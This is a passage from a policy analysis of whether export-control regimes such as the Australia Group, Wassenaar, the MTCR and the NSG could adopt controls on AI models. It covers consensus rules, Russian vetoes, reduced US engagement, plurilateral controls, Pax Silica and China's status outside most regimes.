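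The end-use proposal addresses the lack of agreed rules on which military and security uses of AI are too risky to support. SIPRI points out that states still have none after years of debate. As a result, a licensing officer in one country may refuse an export that an officer in another considers routine. But SIPRI wrote its analysis for a Privacy International-led project on the militarisation of technology, and its examples mostly concern conventional weapons and human rights, so an entry modelled on them, such as one on facial recognition, would not cover a model that designs viruses.

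The Strategist article calling for Australia to lead is more directly about weapons of mass destruction. It calls on the country to repeat its leadership of the 1980s, this time before an attack rather than after one. It argues that Australia must first catch up at home by adopting mandatory safeguards for high-risk and general-purpose AI, with a system for reporting incidents. It also says the government should review its rules on DNA synthesis and new chemical compounds.

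Starting at home makes sense and would give Australia more credibility when it asked others to act. But the article does not propose a threshold or wording for a list entry, so Australian diplomats would still have to work out what to ask the Australia Group to control. They would also need American support, since many of the leading developers are in the United States.

Neither SIPRI nor The Strategist proposes an entry for biological design tools. The threshold of 10²³ operations in the 2023 executive order remains the clearest official starting point, although the order used it only for reporting. A regime that adopted this threshold without a capability test would cover many harmless models but not Model C.

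### Options short of a list entry

Participants could agree on guidance about catch-all controls without adding anything to a list. The US rule of January 2025 included a small example in its "red flags", or warning signs for exporters to look into. One red flag arose when the American subsidiary of a company based outside the partner countries hired a cloud-computing company to train a model above the threshold. The cloud company was expected to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

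The Australia Group could write similar advice for biological models. One warning sign might be a customer who insists on having the weights when online access would be enough for the stated project. Another might be a laboratory that cannot explain why it needs a model trained on dangerous viruses. Shared guidance would also reduce the differences in how countries such as Ireland and France treat an exporter's suspicions, although it could not change their laws. The guidance would do little against a buyer with a convincing cover story.

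A regime's good-practice documents could cover the security of model weights. The American rule made some exports of weights depend on how well the recipient protected them, because a thief needs only one copy. A regime could turn such conditions into shared advice on storing weights abroad, limiting which employees can copy them and reporting thefts. Companies might follow this advice voluntarily, since they already have reasons to prevent theft, and governments could later require it for a licence.

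Brockmann and Héau propose that members of the Australia Group share their experience of using AI in licensing offices. A language model trained on earlier applications could make a first assessment of whether an item needs a licence, and an official would make the final decision. South Korea's nuclear export-control institute already uses an AI system to sort large numbers of items for power plants and research reactors. These tools could help an overworked office apply a complicated entry, but smugglers could also use AI to disguise what they are selling. The proposal would improve how existing controls are applied, but would not itself restrict any AI model.

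Exchanging information on refused customers would be difficult. A company usually needs no licence to export an unlisted model, so there is normally no refusal to report. Australia Group members could at least agree to tell one another about refusals under catch-all controls.

Developers hold most of the useful information and can close a suspicious user's account without involving a licensing office. Governments could ask developers to report serious cases and then pass the warnings to other regime members. Governments would need rules on privacy and commercial secrets, and a way for customers to challenge mistakes, since a wrong report could cut an innocent laboratory off from several suppliers at once. Users who hide their identity would be hard to match across companies.

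## Adopting a control by consensus, and Russia's power to block it

The regimes adopt controls by consensus, so an AI entry could take effect only after a government proposed it and no other participant objected. Russia, which belongs to every regime except the Australia Group, has repeatedly blocked controls since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, has lost interest in at least one of the regimes.

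### From a national proposal to law

A new entry normally begins as a paper from one government. The entry on intrusion software, for example, began as a British proposal. The government's officials describe the technology, explain how it could help someone build a weapon, and suggest wording for the list. For an AI model, they would also want to present evidence of uplift, some of which might be secret or belong to the developer.

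Technical experts from the participating states then judge whether the draft's wording separates dangerous items from ordinary ones, and whether buyers could get the same thing from a country outside the regime. Policy officials consider how much the control would harm trade, and delegates take the revised text back to their capitals, where several ministries may want changes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a Technical Experts Group and a Consultative Group for policy, and it makes the decision at its annual plenary. Wassenaar has an Experts Group and a General Working Group, and the MTCR has a technical experts' meeting.

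A proposal passes by consensus if no state objects, so a government with no strong view can stay silent. A single objection sends the text back to the experts or ends its consideration, and Wassenaar normally holds only one plenary a year, around the start of December. Adding a technology to its list can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*.

Wassenaar publishes its new lists quickly, but national law takes longer to change. The 2025 plenary ended on 4 December, and the secretariat put the new lists online the next day (Chaudfontaine Newsletter, 2025). The European Commission did not update the EU's list to match the regimes' 2025 decisions until September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). That was nine months after the Wassenaar plenary and fourteen months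 after the Australia Group's.

If a government proposed an AI entry to Wassenaar in early 2027 and nobody objected, the plenary could adopt it that December. At the pace of the latest update, EU exporters would then need a licence from about September 2028. If the talks took three years, the plenary would decide in about December 2029 and the EU rule would follow in about September 2030. A compute threshold in the original proposal would be badly out of date by then.

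### What Russia has blocked

Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals for new entries since 2022. Its participants discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), and many of them later adopted these nationally instead. According to SIPRI, Russia has been using its seats in the MTCR, the NSG and Wassenaar to veto new list items, which is arguably the regimes' most significant problem. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary from its 2026 yearbook, reports that a Russian veto was still stopping additions at Wassenaar in 2025.

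Outsiders cannot check this account in detail, because the participants do not publish who objected to which proposal. Another government that disliked a control could have kept quiet and let Russia take the blame. But so many states later controlled the same items on their own that most members probably wanted the controls.

The American control on satellite-image software is apparently the only AI control that a government has proposed to a regime. No public record seems to show who, if anyone, opposed it. The United States brought it to Wassenaar well before Russia invaded Ukraine, so Russia's wartime policy cannot explain all of the delay.

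Russia also appears to be keeping new members out of Wassenaar, which has admitted nobody since India in 2017. Montenegro, a NATO member, began trying to join about ten years ago and believes it meets all the formal conditions. In a government document, Montenegro blames Russia for obstructing new admissions, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), a reprinted Radio Free Europe report. The Russian embassy did not answer the reporters' questions. The European Commission has written that one participating country is blocking Albania's accession, but did not say which.

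Montenegro is an interested party, though its account fits what SIPRI reports about list entries. Its exclusion makes little practical difference to export controls, because it already follows Wassenaar's rules. But if its account is right, Russia uses the consensus rule to retaliate over political disputes as well as to protect its trade, and better drafting of an AI entry would not remove a political objection to it.

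Less is known about the other two regimes. Russia held the MTCR's rotating chair when the invasion began, and most partners stopped working with it. Brockmann recounts that the Russian chair kept making official visits to non-members, starting with Belarus about a week after the invasion. At the plenary that October, under a Swiss chair, the partners agreed on a few editorial changes and clarifications to the list but not on a public statement. They again failed to agree on a statement in 2023, and Brockmann and Héau found no sign that they had chosen the next chair.

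The NSG's members could not agree on a public statement in either year. Both groups need consensus even to issue one, whereas Wassenaar and the Australia Group leave the statement to the chair. The missing statements are therefore evidence of political hostility, but not of a halt in technical work. No public account seems to name a specific nuclear or missile item that Russia has vetoed.

### Why the others cannot expel Russia

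Wassenaar has no procedure for removing a member. CSIS concludes that all 42 states would have to agree to an expulsion, including Russia, which would not vote for its own removal and does not intend to leave. The NSG and the MTCR also decide by consensus, so an attempt to expel Russia from either would probably fail for the same reason.

CSIS warns that even an attempt to expel Russia might alienate other members and leave the regime "minus several". International bodies rarely expel members, and CSIS's example is the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016. The remaining members could close Wassenaar down and start again, as the Western states did with COCOM, but many countries rely on its dual-use list in their own laws.

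The Russian government does not seem to have published its reasons for particular vetoes. According to CSIS, Russia sees membership as a way to maintain its international status, to ensure that Wassenaar "is not directed against it", and to veto proposals that could "harm its economic or security interests". CSIS does not attribute these phrases to any named official, so they are a second-hand account of Russian policy.

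The last of these motives is easy to believe because, after the invasion, the United States, the EU and their allies relied partly on the regimes' control lists to decide which dual-use exports to Russia to restrict. Each new entry that Russia accepts could therefore become part of the next round of sanctions against it.

An entry on AI models would carry the same risk. A team in Russia has already used an American model to write software for a drone swarm, and Russia would probably lose more as a buyer of leading models than it would gain as a supplier. It might accept a control aimed only at terrorists, since Russia and Wassenaar's other participants reaffirmed in 2025 that strong export controls help keep weapons from terrorists. But a control list covers an item regardless of who buys it, so Russia could not be sure that an entry meant for terrorists would not affect its own companies.

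### What the participants still agree on

Russia does not block every change to the control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement reports that in December 2025 its participants updated or clarified entries on lasers, cameras and imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights and vision systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant. This was an improvement on 2022, when the chair reported only that work on the lists had "progressed" (*Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes*, 2022).

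The NSG has gone a little further. In 2022 its members adjusted the entry on flow-forming machines, which can make rotors for uranium centrifuges. In 2023 they added new processes for producing heavy water, which some reactors need, to the Trigger List. In 2025 they extended the turboexpander entry to helium, as the group told treaty members. Russia could have blocked any of these changes, but it is a large nuclear exporter and may see little benefit in helping other countries build a bomb.

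Most of the changes adopted since 2022 concern equipment the regimes already controlled, and several relaxed a control or made it more precise. The proposals known to have failed would have created controls on strategically important technologies. A new category for AI models would clearly be the same kind of proposal as those that failed.

A clarification might have a better chance. The MTCR already controls software specially designed to simulate large missiles, and its partners could add a technical note confirming that such software can include trained neural networks. The note would settle doubt about whether model weights count as software, and officials could present it as tidying-up like the changes the partners accepted in 2022. It would not cover general chatbots, and Russia could still object.

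Wassenaar's members could also agree on advice about protecting model weights. They updated their guidelines on companies' internal compliance programmes in 2025, and Molnár counts 25 such documents on best practice and procedure. Advice on model weights would also need consensus, but Russia would have less reason to oppose it because it would not add items to the lists that Western governments use for sanctions.

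In late 2024 CSIS described an effort to bring highly advanced AI applications into Wassenaar's framework, but the chair did not mention AI in the statement on the 2025 plenary. The participants planned to hold their next plenary in Vienna in December 2026 and had published no outcome as of early that month.

### How the Australia Group decides

The Australia Group also works by consensus, but Russia is not a member. Participants can criticise Russia openly, and in June 2026 they discussed the suspected chemical and biological weapons activities of Russia, Iran and North Korea.

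Brockmann describes how the group changes its lists. National scientists and engineers discuss new technologies in the New and Evolving Technologies Technical Experts' Meeting. The group used to convene technical experts only when a suitable subject was on the agenda, but later made this meeting permanent. Proposals then go to the Implementation Meeting, where licensing and policy officials decide on them by consensus, usually without needing the plenary's approval. A public list of factors guides the choice of items, so outsiders can roughly predict what the group might control next.

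Participants meet for a plenary week each year and usually once more in between. They can also finish a decision between meetings by the silence procedure, as they did for the DNA-synthesis software in 2021. Under this procedure, a change passes unless a government objects by the deadline, which puts the burden on those that want to stop it. But it only works once the participants have more or less agreed on the text.

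Brockmann judges that the Australia Group has found consensus on list changes more consistently than any other regime. In 2022 it added four marine toxins and removed cholera toxin. In 2023 it listed dipropylamine, and in July 2025 its members agreed to add further items "in response to emerging threats" (Australia Group, 2025). They updated the lists again in 2026. The items involved are mostly individual chemicals, toxins and machines whose properties experts can measure, so this record is only a partial guide to how the group would handle software as variable as an AI model.

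AI has been on the group's agenda since at least July 2022, when a guest speaker at the plenary discussed the risks of using AI for drug discovery, the line of research that produced the 40,000 toxic molecules. Australia's chair reported after the 2025 plenary that participants had discussed AI and noted its benefits and risks, and used nearly identical words in 2026.

Repeated wording is weak evidence that nothing happened in between, because much of each statement consists of standard phrases that change little from year to year. The Australia Group also keeps its working papers confidential, so its experts could be well into a draft. But the group publishes every entry on its control lists, and the updated lists it announced in June 2026 contained no AI control. Four years after that first presentation, its members had either not proposed one or not agreed on it.

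### Why like-minded governments still move slowly

Some observers expected the Australia Group to produce more, given how much its members have in common. One difficulty is the number of participants that must agree. Suppose each of the 43, including the EU, had only a 2% chance of objecting to a proposal and decided independently. The chance that nobody objected would be 0.98 to the 43rd power, or about 42%. In practice, governments negotiate until the objections disappear, which improves the odds but takes time and usually narrows the text.

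The members also differ among themselves, even without Russia. India joined in 2018 after years of suspicion that the regimes were keeping advanced technology from developing countries. It has abstained three times in United Nations votes on resolutions that many states read as criticism of the regimes, while most of its partners voted against them. India has not said how it would treat an AI entry, but a government with a growing technology industry might well ask why it should restrict its own companies.

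Brockmann gives several reasons for caution about controlling any new technology, and all of them apply to AI. The technology's characteristics may still be changing, which makes it hard to choose a technical parameter that will last. Governments want to support scientific cooperation and don't want to give up a promising market. They may also disagree about how dangerous the technology is, or suspect that buyers could get it elsewhere. In the case of AI, officials who doubt the evidence of uplift can cite the 2025 laboratory trial, while those who want a control can cite the gains on computer tasks.

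Many states therefore prefer to warn companies and universities about the risks and rely on catch-all controls. This is sensible for unfamiliar laboratory equipment, because the seller usually knows the buyer. Catch-all controls seldom reach the users of a chatbot, so delay in adopting a control does more harm for AI.

The group also lacks high-level political attention. Its regular participants are mostly officials and technical specialists, who can refine an entry but may not have the authority to overrule an economics ministry. Australia permanently chairs the group and runs its small secretariat. This has given it more continuity than the MTCR or the NSG, where initiatives often end when the chair's one-year term does. But it also leaves Australia with most of the work, and Brockmann sees a risk that other members will wait for it to act. He adds that governments now also discuss AI in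 several smaller forums, which compete for the same few experts.

### Reduced American engagement

The United States was until recently a leading member of all four regimes. On 27 March 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told staff he wanted to move away from the forums where the bureau had coordinated controls with allies, including Wassenaar (Export Compliance Daily, *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek Massive Increase in China Penalties*, 2025). According to the trade publication ECM (2025), Kessler called the multilateral system "less effective and less relevant". The United States would instead decide which controls it wanted its allies to impose, and then get them to do so.

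That month the Commerce Department also reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced its officials' contacts with foreign governments. Four Democrats in Congress criticised the new approach. Export Compliance Daily's *Democratic Lawmakers Fear BIS Will Harm Export Controls by Cutting Consultations* (2025) quotes Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as wanting more cooperation with partners.

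An absent delegation cannot block a control, because under the consensus rule only an objection does. But the regimes have relied on the United States for ideas and expertise. It proposed the control on DNA-synthesis software, and it maintains the handbook that explains the Australia Group's lists. A control on AI would depend on American help even more, because American companies and agencies hold much of the evidence on uplift and know best what a developer can measure. Other governments would also hesitate to control a technology whose main supplier took no part in the talks, because their own companies might be bound by rules that American competitors could ignore.

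The effect so far appears modest. The reported travel limits concerned Wassenaar, whose participants still agreed on a set of updates nine months later. There is no public evidence that the United States has withdrawn from the Australia Group's technical work, and it is unclear whether the travel limits still applied in late 2026.

The administration does not seem opposed to controlling AI models as such. The Commerce Department's 2026 letter on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 shows that it will require a licence when it sees a reason to. But the United States acted alone and could relax that requirement without consulting other countries. A regime entry would take much longer to adopt, and the United States could not change the agreed text without every member's consent. An administration that values export controls as bargaining chips therefore has reason to prefer acting by letter.

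### Which regime could act soonest

| Regime | List changes since 2022 | Main obstacles | Most achievable AI measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | New toxins, chemicals and other items | Slow agreement; doubts about the evidence | Narrow entry on closed biological models |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Small technical changes and some heavy-water items | Russia and China can both object; little public evidence | Guidance for licensing officials |
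| MTCR | Editorial changes and clarifications | Russia can object; disputes over statements and the chair | Note that the missile-simulation entry covers trained models |
| Wassenaar | Clarifications and deletions; major additions blocked | Russian vetoes; reduced US engagement | Advice on protecting model weights |

The Australia Group could adopt an AI entry soonest. Russia has no veto there, the group has listed biological software before, and the evidence of uplift is strongest in its field. Its next meeting between plenaries will be in Bratislava, probably in January 2027, since the last two were in January. The next plenary is in Paris in the middle of that year. The group decided on the DNA-synthesis entry about nine months after the United States proposed it. If a government submitted a draft AI entry in Bratislava and the group acted as quickly, it could adopt the entry by the silence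 procedure in the autumn of 2027.

That would be very quick for such a contested subject, and no government is publicly known to have a draft ready. A decision in 2028 or later is more likely, even for an entry limited to specialised biological models with closed weights. An entry covering general chatbots would take longer, because many more companies would object and the group's experts would have to decide how capable at biology a chatbot must be before it needs a licence.

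The NSG has the better recent record of the two regimes that deal with nuclear weapons and missiles, but supporters of a control there would have to persuade China as well as Russia, and they have almost no public evidence of uplift to show them. The MTCR could act quickly only if its partners treated the change as a clarification. Wassenaar is the least promising venue for a new entry, although it is the natural one for AI that helps with hacking or conventional weapons. Supporters of such a control would have to either wait for Russia to change its policy or find a group of states willing to adopt the control without Russia.

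## Controls adopted by smaller groups of states

When Russia blocks a new control in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the other members can still write the text they discussed there into their national laws. Supporters call this method "Wassenaar minus one". It produces a plurilateral control, which a group of willing states adopts in parallel without the agreement of a whole regime. Since 2024 governments have adopted such controls on quantum computers, advanced chips and additive manufacturing, but apparently not on any AI model.

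### How "Wassenaar minus one" works

Wassenaar's list binds exporters only through national law, so states that agree on a control can write it into their own laws without a decision by the regime. Exporters then need a licence, just as they would for an item on Wassenaar's list. But Wassenaar's information-sharing rules apply to items on its list, so these states have to arrange separately to tell one another about refused licences.

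The entries on quantum computers show how closely governments have followed a common text. The British, Canadian and American versions all cover machines with 34 or more qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and set a maximum error rate. The three governments are unlikely to have chosen the same qubit threshold independently.

CSIS compiled a timeline of the controls that states introduced in 2024. The table shows the entries for which the timeline names the technology. A dash means only that CSIS does not mention the item for that country.

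| Date in 2024 | State | Quantum computers | Chips or chipmaking equipment | Additive manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | France | Yes | Yes | – |
| 11 March | United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 19 June | Canada | Yes | Yes | – |
| 1 July | Italy | Yes | Yes | – |
| 6 September | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 September | Netherlands | – | Yes | – |
| 8 September | Japan | Yes | Yes | – |

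Spain, Australia, Finland and Norway also changed their rules between August and October. Norway's government said a control's effectiveness was "dependent on as many countries as possible" adopting the same one, since buyers would otherwise go around it.

The American rule of 6 September gave other countries a commercial reason to adopt equivalent controls by creating a licence exception for exports to countries that do. The Commerce Department judges equivalence one technology at a time. If a partner has matched the American control on quantum computers but not the one on metal 3D printers, a US company can send it a quantum computer without applying for a licence but has to apply for the printer. When CSIS wrote, eleven countries were eligible for at least some of the 24 technologies covered: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia.

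The exception works only if the United States and its partners know where the important suppliers are. CSIS warns that without an up-to-date map of the companies involved, the group could leave out a key producer. If a partner does not adopt an equivalent control, the United States may fall back on "long-arm" measures, which apply American rules to products that foreign companies make with American technology.

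### From national lists to a common EU list

Separate national controls are especially easy to get around inside the European Union. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, pointed out that goods controlled in one member state can move freely to another, which may not control them, and leave the EU from there. After February 2024, for example, a French company needed a licence to send a listed quantum computer to a buyer outside the EU, but generally did not need one to send it to another member state.

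In May 2024 EU ministers considered a Commission white paper proposing a legal way to adopt controls that Russia had vetoed at Wassenaar. Much of European industry wanted something similar. VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 engineering companies, urged governments to go ahead despite Russian vetoes. The Confederation of Finnish Industries complained that the deadlock at Wassenaar had led to more unilateral decisions within the EU, and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU said that smaller companies struggled with conflicting national rules.

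The Commission moved these controls to the EU's common list in September 2025, adding quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and additive manufacturing machines. The update took effect that November, about 21 months after the French control. SIPRI attributes the move directly to the Russian veto, which it says led the EU and a growing number of states to control items proposed and discussed at Wassenaar.

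A second update followed on 14 September 2026. According to The Brussels Times, it added:

- equipment for developing and inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chipmaking, and machines that clean single wafers
- some advanced computing chips and the electronic assemblies that contain them
- additive manufacturing equipment for energetic materials, a category that includes explosives and propellants
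- certain heat-resistant composites, position sensors and equipment for making silicon carbide fibres.

The Commission said that the update reflected the regimes' 2025 decisions and also "additional commitments accepted by EU Member States within the Wassenaar Arrangement". These additional commitments seem to cover items on which Wassenaar as a whole did not agree. The Commission can thus treat the willing states' promises to one another as a reason to change EU law, even though Russia blocked the regime from adopting them.

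The Council of the EU and the European Parliament had two months to examine the 2026 update, so it could not take effect before about mid-November. It is unclear whether the EU had published the final text by early December.

Neither update appears to cover AI models. The 2026 additions the Commission announced are all equipment, chips and materials, so they would not require an EU company to get a licence to export a finished model.

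### Whether the method would work for AI models

Wassenaar minus one depends on having an existing draft to copy. By the time Russia objected to the proposal on quantum computers, specialists had worked out which machines to control and how to measure them. No regime has published a comparable draft for AI models that could help with weapons, so a smaller group would have to write its own. Like a full regime, it would have to choose whether to define the controls by training compute, data, capability or purpose, but fewer governments would have to accept the result.

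A small group of states could be enough to control the weights of the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, Google's main AI laboratory has its headquarters in London, and Mistral is based in Paris. The United States, the United Kingdom and France would therefore cover most of the leading developers outside China. Other partners would matter mainly because companies store copies of the weights there. A group that wanted to control biological design tools would need far more members, because universities and small companies in many countries can build them.

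The American licence exception could be adapted to closed weights fairly easily. If the United States and Japan adopted the same entry, an American developer could copy its model to a data centre in Japan without applying for a licence. The Japanese government would require a licence before anybody sent the weights on to a third country. Japan would gain easier access to American models, and the United States would not have to rely on enforcing its own law abroad.

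Leaving out one supplier would weaken a control on AI more than a control on machines. Suppose ten companies each make a tenth of the world's supply of some machine, and nine are in countries that adopt a control. A refused buyer can turn to the tenth company, but it has a limited number to sell and may need years to build another factory. If the companies make AI models instead, and the tenth publishes the weights of a model as good as the others', every refused buyer can download it the same day. Chinese companies already publish the weights of very capable models, so a group without China could delay the spread of an ability only while its own models were ahead of China's.

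Partners could also disagree about whether the risk justifies a control. A reluctant government cannot veto a plurilateral control, but it can decline to adopt one, and its companies may then keep exporting what their foreign competitors cannot. The other governments could respond by denying it the licence exception for that technology. Alternatively, the United States could apply its own rules to models trained abroad on American chips, as its short-lived rule of January 2025 would have done. Either step would put pressure on a government that the group needed as a partner.

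Some evidence of such disagreements already exists. In June 2026, nearly three dozen countries signed an American-led declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Signatories could still control exports of a few dangerous models, since export controls are separate from domestic regulation. But governments that have promised to avoid strict rules will probably want strong evidence of uplift first, and the public evidence is mixed even for biology.

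Any member of an informal group could also repeal its national rule whenever it liked. This would help if the chosen test went out of date, but it gives companies in the other member states less assurance that their competitors will remain under the same rules.

### Proposals for a successor to Wassenaar

Some governments and companies want a more permanent arrangement. Two Swedish industry associations called on the EU to set up its own export-control regime, separate from Wassenaar. In April 2024 Japan's economy ministry said export controls were "at a turning point" and proposed closer cooperation with non-members such as Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines. CSIS describes proposals for small regimes modelled on the G7 that would include other important technology suppliers such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. Supporters expect a small group to share information more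 readily and decide faster.

CSIS is sceptical that governments will found a new institution soon. European governments worry that a new group would openly target China and damage their trade with it. Such a group would also not reach most of the countries where enforcement is weak. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls and that nearly 150 have weak oversight.

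The experts CSIS cites think export controls are more likely to develop through licence exceptions for countries with matching controls. Such a system needs no secretariat or founding treaty and can expand one country and one technology at a time. It would suit AI reasonably well, because governments could begin with a narrow control on closed biological models and add others as the evidence improved. But the United States decides which countries qualify, so the system depends on its willingness to coordinate. The exception dates from the Biden administration, and the Trump administration has shown less interest in coordination.

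### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The Trump administration has formed a group called Pax Silica to secure the supply chains behind AI. The United States signed the founding declaration with Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom on 12 December 2025, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). India joined during an international AI summit in early 2026. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that by June 2026 the group had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan.

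The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is mainly about trade and investment. It lists "frontier foundation models", the most capable general-purpose AI systems, among several technologies on which members should form partnerships. Members also promise to try to give trusted partners access to "the full stack" of AI technology, which is close to the opposite of an export control, at least among members. The closest the text comes to a restriction is a sentence on cooperating to enforce each country's existing policies for protecting sensitive technologies.

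Ten of the members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's announcement, reports that they agreed to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems, and "sensitive technologies". The latter include goods, software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a significant military advantage.

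AI models could easily fit this second category. A stolen model that helped a hostile state design missiles would be software, or at least knowledge, that gave that state a military advantage. But the definition contains no technical threshold, so an exporter could not use it to decide whether a particular model needed a licence. It also emphasises military, intelligence and economic advantage, which makes it poorly suited to the danger that a lone attacker might use a model to make a pathogen.

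The signatories proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policies, the adoption of AI in important industries, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and the security and resilience of AI technology. The last would be the natural place to discuss controls on model weights. Nobody has announced that the group will discuss them, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that the signatories left open how they would carry out their commitments.

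The declaration created no immediate trade restrictions. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes it as political cooperation without the legal obligations of a treaty. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the signatories also have no common control list and no binding system for jointly limiting exports to China.

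| | Wassenaar list entry | Parallel national controls | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | All 42 participants | Only the states that adopt the control | The ten signatories |
| Describes exact items | Yes | Yes | No, only broad categories |
| Exporters need a licence | Once national law changes | Once national law changes | Not because of the declaration |
| General AI models | No entry | None known | Might count as sensitive technology |

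The programmes linked to Pax Silica also concentrate on physical goods. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a fund for critical minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. In August it invited bids for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million available. Such a system might help customs officers find smuggled chips, but it could not detect model weights sent over the internet.

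Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have signed Pax Silica but belong to neither Wassenaar nor the Australia Group. The other six signatories belong to both. Israel and Singapore already apply controls similar to Wassenaar's. An agreement on protecting model weights in Qatar and the Emirates could be useful if American companies stored their models in data centres there.

The EU did not sign in San Francisco. Before the meeting, some member states objected to vague definitions, to the term "superintelligence" and to the risk of losing control over their own regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). They wanted clearer, more objective criteria for what counted as sensitive because they feared a loose definition would let Washington press them to adopt new restrictions. According to a footnote in the final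 text, some participants take "Super Intelligence" to mean simply artificial intelligence.

Member states authorised the Commission to negotiate only four days before the ceremony, too late for it to get permission to sign. American officials expected the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within days, but it is unclear whether they did. Ten governments and the EU needed a footnote to agree on what to call the technology, so they would probably find it much harder to agree on a technical threshold for controlling it.

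### Economic blocs and the regimes' legitimacy

Small groups of rich technology suppliers can look as if they are protecting their industries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers call Pax Silica a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the supply of chips. Chinese state media similarly describe the San Francisco Declaration as an attempt to shut China out. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, cites Euronews reporting that France has been one of the group's strongest European critics and has called it an attempt to "colonize Europe".

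This could also harm the regimes. Countries outside them have more reason to copy their control lists if they believe the lists exist to prevent weapons proliferation, which India long doubted. If the governments that run the regimes also restrict technology for commercial advantage, other countries may start to doubt the purpose of both sets of controls. An AI control would be especially open to this suspicion because the models are very valuable commercially and some of the evidence about weapons is secret.

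The strongest reply applies to Wassenaar minus one, not to Pax Silica. Under Wassenaar minus one, governments adopted items from proposals that all Wassenaar participants had been able to examine, including states that might be wary of a Western bloc, such as India and Turkey. SIPRI found that technical discussions in the regimes still advanced in 2025 and that no state made a serious effort to dismantle the regimes. So far, the plurilateral controls have therefore relied on the regimes' expertise without replacing the regimes. They may still weaken the regimes over time if governments start sending their best specialists to smaller meetings instead.

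The members of Pax Silica cannot make the same claim, because they did not draw their definitions from a regime's technical work. They can reasonably answer that their declaration is voluntary and imposes no restrictions that need justifying, but that answer would no longer be enough if they turned their broad categories into licence requirements. Bean defends the group but acknowledges criticism that it is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, which leaves out Canada and Mexico.

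Security is also an argument against holding the technical discussion of AI at Wassenaar. To justify a control on a model, a government would have to explain in front of Russian officials what the model can do for a weapons designer. The Australia Group could discuss models that help with biological or chemical weapons without that problem. If some of its members remained unconvinced, the rest could adopt the draft nationally and the others could join later.

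## China's position outside three of the regimes

A group of willing states could leave Russia out of an AI control without losing an important supplier of models. Leaving out China would weaken the control much more, because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and has a full say in its decisions, but it is not a member of the Australia Group, the MTCR or Wassenaar. Those three regimes cover nearly all the weapons for which there is public evidence of AI uplift.

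### How far China follows the regimes

After joining the NSG in 2004, China changed its regulations on nuclear and nuclear-related dual-use exports to match the group's guidelines, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010). A buyer of nuclear items must now accept international safeguards on all its nuclear activities. China also adopted a catch-all control, so a Chinese company that knew a customer wanted its AI model for a foreign nuclear weapons programme should in principle need a licence.

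China's membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group has not ended disputes about its nuclear exports. Since 2004, China has supplied Pakistan with more power reactors, even though Pakistan does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. China argued that an agreement made before it joined the group covers the reactors, but the United States rejected that argument.

China also applied to the other three regimes in the 2000s, according to SIPRI, and it still follows some of their rules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* reports that China agreed to apply the MTCR's guidelines. In 2002 it issued regulations on missile, biological and chemical exports, with lists broadly similar to those of the MTCR and the Australia Group. These regulations took up more than half of a government white paper on non-proliferation the following year, as Lieggi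 notes in *China's White Paper on Nonproliferation*.

| Regime | China's status | What China does about the list |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Participant since 2004 | Changed its regulations to match the guidelines |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Applied but not admitted | Agreed to apply the guidelines; has its own list |
| Australia Group | Applied but not admitted | Has its own lists of biological and chemical items |
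| Wassenaar Arrangement | Applied but not admitted | Does not use the regime's list |

An AI entry adopted by the Australia Group would not take effect in China unless the Chinese government chose to copy it. China has copied parts of the regimes' lists before, when it wanted other countries to see it as a responsible supplier and hoped to join them, but it has less reason to do so now.

### Why the applications stalled

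SIPRI says the applications failed because members were concerned about China's "proliferation patterns". As the applications dragged on, China lost interest in joining.

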